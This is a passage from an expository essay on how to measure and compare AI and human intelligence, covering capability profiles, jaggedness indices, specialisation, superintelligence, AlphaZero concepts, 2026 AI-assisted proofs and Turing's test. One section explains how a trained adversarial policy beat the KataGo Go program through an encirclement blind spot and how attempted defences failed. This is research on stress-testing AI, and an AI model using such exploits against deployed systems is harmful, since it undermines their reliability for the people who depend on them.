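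Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three made-up systems and don't score any real ones. Good tests don't yet exist for many of the faculties on the list. In March 2026 they announced a competition, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

A profile can also be easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. It beats half of the people on each faculty, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal curve, one in eleven would be. A system that is just above the median on every faculty therefore has a profile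 that is rather unusual among people.

Burnell and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of the list. They took it from research on humans, so it leaves out anything that only machines can do. Some AI systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and some generate images without having to draw them by hand. Language models also take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop more such abilities, and they say that later versions of the list will need ways to include them. Until then, a system could gain an important new ability without any change in its profile.

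### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also test ten abilities but add the results together. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of studies of how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of the narrow abilities for machines and made each broad ability worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

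| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

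GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so it makes some sense to call it the more intelligent model. But its profile was still very unlike a person's, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, which almost every adult does all day. These figures are now out of date, and Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a later model to their project page by August 2026.

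The totals depend on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten abilities (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) are more or less school subjects, which language models are good at. These three supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If they counted as one ability and the resulting eight abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 47 and GPT-4 would score 19. Burnell and colleagues have no separate category for mathematics or for reading and writing, and they treat speed as something to measure across all the faculties.

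They also think existing frameworks lack robust comparisons with human performance. It would be useful to know how many well-educated adults would score 100. Probably few would, since the tests include keeping a musical beat and recalling the layout of a design.

Because of the 10-point cap, the score can show that a machine has reached human level in every area, but not how far it exceeds that level in any of them. GPT-5 already had all the points available for mathematics, so a model that could prove theorems no human can prove would score no higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the cap because they wanted to measure human-level AI rather than the combined skills of all experts.

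### When does a mixed profile exceed human level?

Suppose system A scores at the 99th percentile on five faculties and the 20th on the other five, while system B scores at the 60th on all ten. Which is more intelligent depends on how the scores are combined.

| Rule | System A | System B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 59.5 | 60 | B, barely |
| Weakest faculty | 20 | 60 | B |
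| Strongest faculty | 99 | 60 | A |
| Faculties above the human median | 5 | 10 | B |
| Average distance from the human mean, in standard deviations | +0.74 | +0.25 | A |

Both systems are above the median person on average, but only B is above the median at everything. Their averages are almost tied when measured in percentiles, but A's is well ahead in standard deviations, because the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean and the 20th is only 0.84 below it.

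GPT-5's scores are an extreme case. Their arithmetic mean is 57 percent of the maximum, but their geometric mean is zero, because it is a root of the scores' product and one score is zero.

No rule is right for every purpose. Coey suggests in *On Jaggedness* that the best performance matters most when a single success is enough, as with a correct proof or a new drug, and the worst matters most when a single failure can do irreversible harm. Both matter for a self-driving car, which can prevent accidents by sensing more than a human driver does and by avoiding mistakes that no human driver would make. By these criteria, A would be better for research that uses its strong faculties, and B would be safer for unsupervised work across many fields.

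The definition of superintelligence comes closest to the rule of the weakest faculty, because it requires a system to far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither A nor B comes close to meeting that definition. But A might still transform a whole field of science, so a system can have some of the effects people expect from a superintelligence without being one.

### Jaggedness in current systems

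AI researchers call a profile like A's "jagged". The term comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. More generally, Toner writes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI models keep getting better but also keep failing at a confusing set of things.

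Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. Take a model's score *x* on a task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

They cut off any *z* above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme result can't swamp the others. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the *z* values across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

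*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

A system that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of zero. System A's index is 1.58 and system B's is 0.

As an example, Morris and colleagues compared two of Google's models with people on two tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 15 problems, on which people averaged 6.24. ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule, and people averaged 64.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, but only 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 1.02 standard deviations below it. Its index was 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both tests, scoring 14.25 and 75 percent, and its index fell to 0.91 because its performance was more even.

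Part of that fall may be an illusion. Nobody can score more than 15 on AIME, so the model's mathematics score had little room to improve, while its puzzle-solving score could still catch up. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were. The comparison groups also differ, because the people who take AIME are strong young mathematicians. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would probably have been much further ahead in mathematics and would have looked more jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few for a real profile.

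The unevenness also appears in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported in November that the estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

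The gap between 79 and 25 percent doesn't prove that the agents are jagged in the sense Morris and colleagues use, because people may also find serving code harder. Testing this would require giving human engineers the same tasks. But with a gap this large, an average success rate would be a poor basis for deciding which jobs to hand over to the agents.

Jaggedness can also appear within a single subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a language model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Small changes in wording or formatting can cause this. A user may therefore know the model's average accuracy but not know whether to trust a particular answer.

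People's abilities are uneven too, but people manage this better than AI systems do. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), much of the difference lies in metacognition. A student who gets a D halfway through a course can notice the problem and work harder. A person who monitors their own performance can recover from errors that would build up in a machine, even if the machine is better at each step. Our expectations of AI systems are also often badly wrong because we assume that a mind that can do one thing can do related things, as people can.

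Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they acknowledge that it may be only a stage in AI development, because a sufficiently advanced system might notice its own weaknesses and train itself until they were gone. They also think a system could reach human level on average without becoming human-like, since its strengths and weaknesses could still be quite different from ours.

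### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

A system can have both strengths and weaknesses even within a single game. Since 2016 the best Go programs have been stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest, by rewarding it for winning against a fixed copy. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

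The attacker won by exploiting a mistake KataGo made about which stones were safe, not by playing Go well. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring of stones KataGo had built. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved, although a reasonably good human player would have seen the danger many moves earlier.

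People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo beats the best humans and the attacking program beats KataGo, but weak amateurs beat the attacking program. So no single ranking can put all of them in the right order, even though Go is one narrow skill with clear rules and a winner in every game.

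In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the flaw. They trained KataGo on hand-made positions that featured the trick, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

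This is a severe test, because the attacker had a very large number of practice games against an opponent that never changed, which hardly any human player has had to face. Still, a person who fell for the trick would probably be suspicious the next time, while KataGo starts every game with the same network. Go is also a fairly easy place to fix such a weakness, because the rules stay the same and programs can generate as many practice games as they need. If very strong average performance can hide a blind spot in Go, it can probably hide one in medicine or law, where testing is much harder.

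### Specialists or a generalist?

All of these measures treat a gap in a system's abilities as a defect. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a mistake. They say that humans aren't general either. We are good at the tasks that mattered for our survival, and we think of ourselves as general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player of all time, but he is not good at chess by the standard of computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult.

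Their main argument for specialisation is that resources are limited, so a system that uses all its energy and computing power on one task should do better at it than a system that spreads them over many. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem, and cases of "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. They argue that AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that, and that a different AI should do a task such as folding laundry.

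Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of abilities, but it brings back the problem of relying on a single number. One system might reach amateur strength at chess in a minute and never improve, while another takes a day and becomes world champion. Which one learns faster depends on the level the tester has in mind. The proposal also leaves open what makes a task useful.

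Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk rejected the claim that human intelligence is not general, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

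Both sides seem right about different things. People can't learn most of the tasks that are mathematically possible, but almost nobody wants a machine for those. For the same reason, the no-free-lunch theorem is weak support for the case for specialists. It averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. Skill at reading, for example, helps with law, history and programming. The language models behind the mathematical results of 2026 had learned from text on nearly every subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that broader learning always means shallower skill.

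There is also a practical case for generality. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan will struggle with a long project however well it reasons. For similar reasons, Morris and colleagues argue that a very low level of general ability limits what a system can do with its strengths.

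Goldfeder and colleagues accept that breadth is valuable, but they would get it by combining specialists. Some large models already work a little like this, sending different inputs to different parts of the network. A language model that can run AlphaFold can use its superhuman skill at protein prediction without having that skill itself. But something in the combined system still has to choose a specialist, give it the problem in a usable form and notice when its answer is wrong. That requires some understanding of every field involved and depends heavily on metacognition, one of the five faculties with the fewest good tests.

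## Would a superintelligence be a different kind of mind?

Bostrom's quality superintelligence would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees. That sounds like a "different kind of mind", which some critics say is impossible. The two sides often argue about different claims, because the phrase can mean at least three things.

A mind can differ from a human mind in construction, if it has different parts or a different organisation. It can differ in reach, if it gets results that people could never get in practice. It can also differ in understanding, if it grasps things that people could not understand even with a patient teacher.

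One of these differences does not imply another. An octopus is built very differently from us, with most of its neurons in its arms, but nobody expects it to have ideas we couldn't follow. A computer can find the prime factors of a 100-digit number, which no unaided person could do in a lifetime, yet a schoolchild can understand the answer and check it by multiplying the factors.

Current AI systems are already built differently from people. They run on chips, developers can copy them, and they have learned from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. The dispute is therefore mainly about reach and understanding.

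### The comparison with chimpanzees

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks people can do. The gap would be similar to the one between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is strong, quick and good at many things, but it could not design a bridge however long it tried.

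In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky used the same comparison to argue that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. He said we tend to picture it as running from the village idiot to Einstein, but those two would be at almost the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and has largely the same regions, and our lineages split only several million years ago. Evolution didn't have to redesign the brain to produce ours. If a fairly modest change led to science and spacecraft, Yudkowsky sees no reason why another could not have effects just as large.

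The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is good evidence that a superintelligence could do and understand things we can't, since no teacher could get a chimpanzee to see why there are infinitely many prime numbers. But chimpanzee and human brains are very alike, so a mind could be far beyond ours without being built on strange principles.

But part of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from culture. The psychologists Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, and much better at social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. A person who grew up without language or teachers would not build a spacecraft either. On this account, people differ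 from chimpanzees largely because they can learn from one another and build on what they learn over many generations.

That weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it, because the ability to absorb a culture is itself a difference between minds. The more serious weakness is still that one such step below us is little evidence that there is another above us.

### Questions that may be closed to us

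The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that there are truths people can't understand. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the electron, even though electrons are real. He thought it would be odd if evolution had given our species, alone among animals, a mind with no such limits.

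McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain produces it, but argued that we have no way to form a concept of that property. We can't get the concept from introspection, which shows us our experiences but nothing about the brain that causes them, or from studying the brain, where we observe cells and chemistry but no experiences. Any concept we introduce to explain what we observe in the brain will be another physical concept. McGinn concluded that consciousness has a natural explanation that we will never find.

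The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the monkey is a poor model for us, because it can't understand the question about electrons any more than the answer. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness and can reject bad answers, which suggests that they already partly understand the problem. McGinn could accept this and still hold that some minds can understand a question but not its answer, though he would need a better example than the monkey.

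If McGinn is right, a mind that forms concepts in other ways might understand consciousness and be unable to explain it to us, which would be a difference in understanding in the strictest sense. But his evidence is largely that people have tried to explain consciousness and failed, and failing to find an answer is weak evidence that people couldn't understand it. Mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, before an AI-assisted proof in November 2026, though whether people can understand that proof is a separate question.

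In a 2022 essay, *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert went further and considered questions that we can't even ask. We might be unaware of how much we are missing, as a single-celled organism is. Human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, much like sentences, and language evolved to help our ancestors deal with their surroundings and one another. Wolpert suggested that it would be a remarkable coincidence if that format were adequate to describe everything that exists.

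This argument is very hard to test because nobody can give an example of something unimaginable. It is a fair warning against assuming that human thought is complete. But a digital superintelligence would also store and produce finite strings of symbols, so if that format leaves out part of reality, the machine may miss that part too.

### Universal computers and universal explainers

The best-known argument against a difference in kind comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can do whatever any other computing machine can do once it has a description of that machine. He modelled its operations on a human clerk with pencil and paper. A person can therefore follow any program step by step, including a superintelligence's program, if it has one. On this argument, a person could compute anything a machine can, and the two differ only in speed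 and memory.

The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any mind can. He compares this to how other systems become universal all at once. A calculating device that can do only certain sums may be one small change away from a computer that can run any program, and there is no higher class of computer beyond that. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold. In his view, chimpanzees can't follow us because they are below it, but a superintelligence would be above the same threshold as we are. He thinks that believing only a higher being could explain some part of the world is hardly different from believing in the supernatural.

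The standard reply to the argument from universal computation is that it leaves out time and memory. A person who carried out one step of a program every second, day and night, for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion steps. An ordinary processor does that many in little more than a second. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. The argument therefore sets no limit on how much more a superintelligence could do in practice than a person can.

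A person can also follow a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Nearly everyone accepts that the man doesn't come to understand Chinese, though Searle's conclusion, that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, is still disputed. Similarly, a clerk who spent 6,000 years working out a superintelligence's next word might have no idea why it was that word. Deutsch therefore needs a further argument to get from universal computation to the claim that people are universal explainers.

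Deutsch answers that people can add speed and memory to themselves. They already do so with writing, libraries and computers, and in future they might add to their brains directly. If an explanation involves too much routine work for one person, a computer can do it. Deutsch also distinguishes an explanation from the process it explains. A person can understand why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day without following the path of every molecule.

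This is convincing wherever a short explanation exists, but there may not always be one. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways of colouring the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. Their computer proof took up about 200 terabytes. People can understand the statement and how the program searched, but nobody knows why the limit is 7,825, beyond the fact that no colouring worked.

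Deutsch could say that this is a fact with no deeper explanation, rather than an explanation people can't grasp. A harder case for him would be an explanation of ten million pages in which every page matters. A person might get through it with enough artificial memory, but if the artificial part did most of the thinking, it would be odd to say that the person understood the explanation. Genewein and colleagues had a similar difficulty in defining superintelligence, because people could match any machine by first building one and giving it the task.

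So Deutsch has a good case against an absolute barrier between human minds and digital ones. His case against a practical barrier is weaker, because such a barrier would depend on how long the explanations turn out to be and how far people can compress them.

### If intelligence is not one ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, though both sides tend to assume it does. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which hardly any person could do. Kelly compares ranking intelligence on a single scale to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with people at the top, when living species are more like the tips of a branching tree. He expects AI to produce many new types of mind, each good at different things,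 and thinks engineering trade-offs will stop any one of them from being best at everything.

Brock makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extrapolated the trend. Brock objects that school grades are stages human children happen to pass through, and that there is no reason to treat them as distances along one dimension. If he is right, we can't infer anything definite from the trend about what comes after the best human student.

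Kelly's objection counts against describing a mind as "a thousand times smarter" than ours, and it supports the idea that machines will differ from people in how they are built. But it doesn't undermine most of the argument about reach and understanding, because those are claims about particular results and ideas. Whether anyone can understand a certain proof doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one quantity or many. We can also compare two minds without a single scale if one of them is at least as good at everything and better at some things.

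The continuum that Genewein and colleagues use has "Universal AI" at its upper end, a theoretical agent that is the best possible learner across all computable environments. Because the scale is continuous, every difference on it is a difference of degree, but what a mind can do could still change abruptly at some point along it, just as water freezes at a particular temperature.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

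Chess is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to teach people a superhuman machine's ideas. Because AlphaZero learned without any human games, it could have developed ideas that no human player has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

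They began by looking for patterns in AlphaZero's neural network. Each chess position produces a long list of numbers inside the network, and Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, or a vector *v*. To find one, they solved:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. The concepts of most interest were those that unfold over several moves and give a reason for a plan.

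Two filters then removed most of the candidates. A concept had to contain information present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's own games but missing from its representation of human games, which made it plausibly new. It also had to be teachable, meaning that it helped another AI system that didn't already have the concept choose better moves. Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each consisting of a position and AlphaZero's continuation.

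In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and some of its calculations, and afterwards tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans and weren't just copying a pattern. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew, but that people can understand it.

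The study supports that conclusion only for the concepts it tested. Four players are too few to estimate the typical gain, and some of the gain could come from practice with this type of puzzle. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so players may partly have learned to predict its choices. The search would also have missed any concept that takes a more complicated form than a single direction in the network.

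The filter for teachability is a bigger problem for the question of whether a superintelligence would be a different kind of mind. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the puzzles were unlikely to include whatever is hardest to teach. Their study showed, as intended, that some superhuman ideas are within human understanding, but it did not show that all are. The lessons also didn't make the grandmasters AlphaZero's equals, because using an idea well requires the calculation to see when it works. In chess, the difference in reach is very large, but there is so far little sign of a difference in understanding.

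### A proof that people simplified within days

Mathematics is a better test because machines now produce results there that people had failed to find. One of the clearest cases is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false, and the task is to determine whether some assignment meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed number *c* above zero. Many later papers used the conjecture to argue that other problems are hard.

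On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it. The next day came Anthropic (2026), *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with a refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with *n* variables and *m* conditions, the algorithm takes time:

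(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The O stands for constants that don't depend on *n* or *m*. The exponent of 2 divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *c*, whatever value *c* has.

The ratio log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constants and use base-2 logarithms, it equals 1 when *n* is 65,536 and falls to one half only when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated that, with the constants included, the algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could ever hold a larger input. The refutation changed what people know about 3-SAT, but it didn't give anyone a faster way to solve it.

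People understood the central idea quickly. By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible speed. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's for learning the argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they called elementary and self-contained. They said the main ideas were their own but ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring approaches and working out details (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

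The hypothesis had gone unrefuted for 27 years, so there was a difference in reach over that period, although people might have refuted it eventually. There was no lasting difference in understanding, which would mean that people can't follow an idea even with a good teacher. At least one of the simpler proofs came from people working with an AI system, but help from a machine is a form of teaching.

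People can check a proof written by another person without understanding it, so a hard-to-read proof does not show that its author has an alien mind. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. He understood it only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous results, also proved by people.

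### A proof that nobody yet understands

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

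The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, 250 days a year, reading them would take a century. Konstantin Kakaes, a journalist at *Quanta Magazine*, predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

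On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of several AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, but it didn't fully prove any of them and relied on the Lean code for the rest.

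People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't explain the proof. This is the best current candidate for a practical difference in understanding. However, the proof is only two weeks old, and most of its original length turned out to be unnecessary. If mathematicians can explain the central argument in a few hundred pages within several years, the case will look like a larger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If they still rely on the code after decades of effort, it will support Bostrom more than Deutsch.

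Either way, human understanding has practical value. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he had no doubt mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in several hundred earlier results from OpenAI once they understood them. He added that the alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

### Do machines solve different types of problem?

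A few famous cases may not be typical, so another way to look for a difference in kind is to compare large numbers of AI and human solutions.

Many open problems are about whether a statement holds in every case. Either a proof or a single counterexample settles such a problem. Searching for counterexamples seems to suit a machine that is merely fast, since it can try an enormous number of candidates and needs only one to work. If AI systems were solving these problems by speed alone, we might expect an unusually large share of their solutions to be counterexamples.

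djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found no sign of this. He ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and looked at how people or machines had settled them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent. The two counts probably overlap, so they aren't fully independent, but they agree.

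But the pace was very different. AI had helped to resolve 32 of djbinder's top 100 problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. This doesn't seem to have required a vast number of copies working on each problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which they say rules out groups of 10,000 agents.

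By this measure, AI mathematicians produce the same mixture of results as human ones, much sooner. That fits a difference of degree better than one of kind. But "counterexample" and "general proof" are broad categories. A dull proof by cases and a proof that founds a new field both count as general proofs, so two different ways of thinking could produce the same proportions. People also chose the problems. A mind with mathematical interests unlike ours might do its most unusual work on questions nobody has thought to ask, and a ranking based on human papers would miss that work.

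### Would a machine form different ideas?

In *The Atomic Human* (2024), Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, estimates that people communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute, while computers can exchange data hundreds of millions of times faster. He describes human intelligence as "locked in" because people can take in and pass on so little information. This difference is a reason to expect a machine to have different ideas from ours, even if it isn't cleverer than we are.

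Because a speaker can say so little, the listener has to fill in the rest, which requires a rich model of the world and of the speaker. People also need ideas that fit into a few words, such as "debt" or "gravity". A machine that can send its whole memory to another machine might instead work directly with a huge amount of detail. Its different construction would then lead it to understand things differently, because its reasons might have no short version in human terms.

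The mathematics of 2026 offers some support for the reply that language models pick up our abstractions from human writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite technique of his, and two papers that had developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces one type of geometric space with another type of object from a different field. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. The model had used a human idea where no one had thought to use it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems similar, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

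Human writing can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero learned without it, and Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that its network had still developed many of the concepts that human players use. A machine that communicates fast still has other limits. A network has a fixed size and can't store every position it meets, so it has to find patterns that cover many positions, and some of those will be the patterns that people found.

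Lawrence's argument may become stronger as training changes. A model that learns mainly from rewards for correct results is less tied to human ideas than one that learns mainly by predicting human text, and copies of a model that exchange data directly don't need to put their thoughts into words. AlphaZero is an early example of a machine that developed some ideas of its own, and its differences from people are fairly subtle. Schut and colleagues found that its new concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. They suspect that players learn early which ideas belong in which positions and seldom look outside them, while AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

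## What does the Turing test measure when the machine is better than people?

A machine that is better than people can fail the Turing test by being too good. Turing saw this problem in 1950, and his answers to it are still a good guide to what the test can measure in such a machine.

### The rules

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit where the interrogator can't see them, and they type their answers so that their voices give nothing away. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong guess, so if the interrogator asks about his hair, he might claim that his longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.

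Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

Typed answers also separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses can boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration. The questions can otherwise be about almost anything, including poetry, arithmetic and chess.

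Turing's rules set no time limit, number of games or passing score. He didn't specify how clever the human witness should be, or whether that person could use a calculator. He first described the human witness as a woman and later as a man, so some readers have thought that the machine has to imitate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely, because Turing later spoke of a machine that pretends to be a man or imitates a brain.

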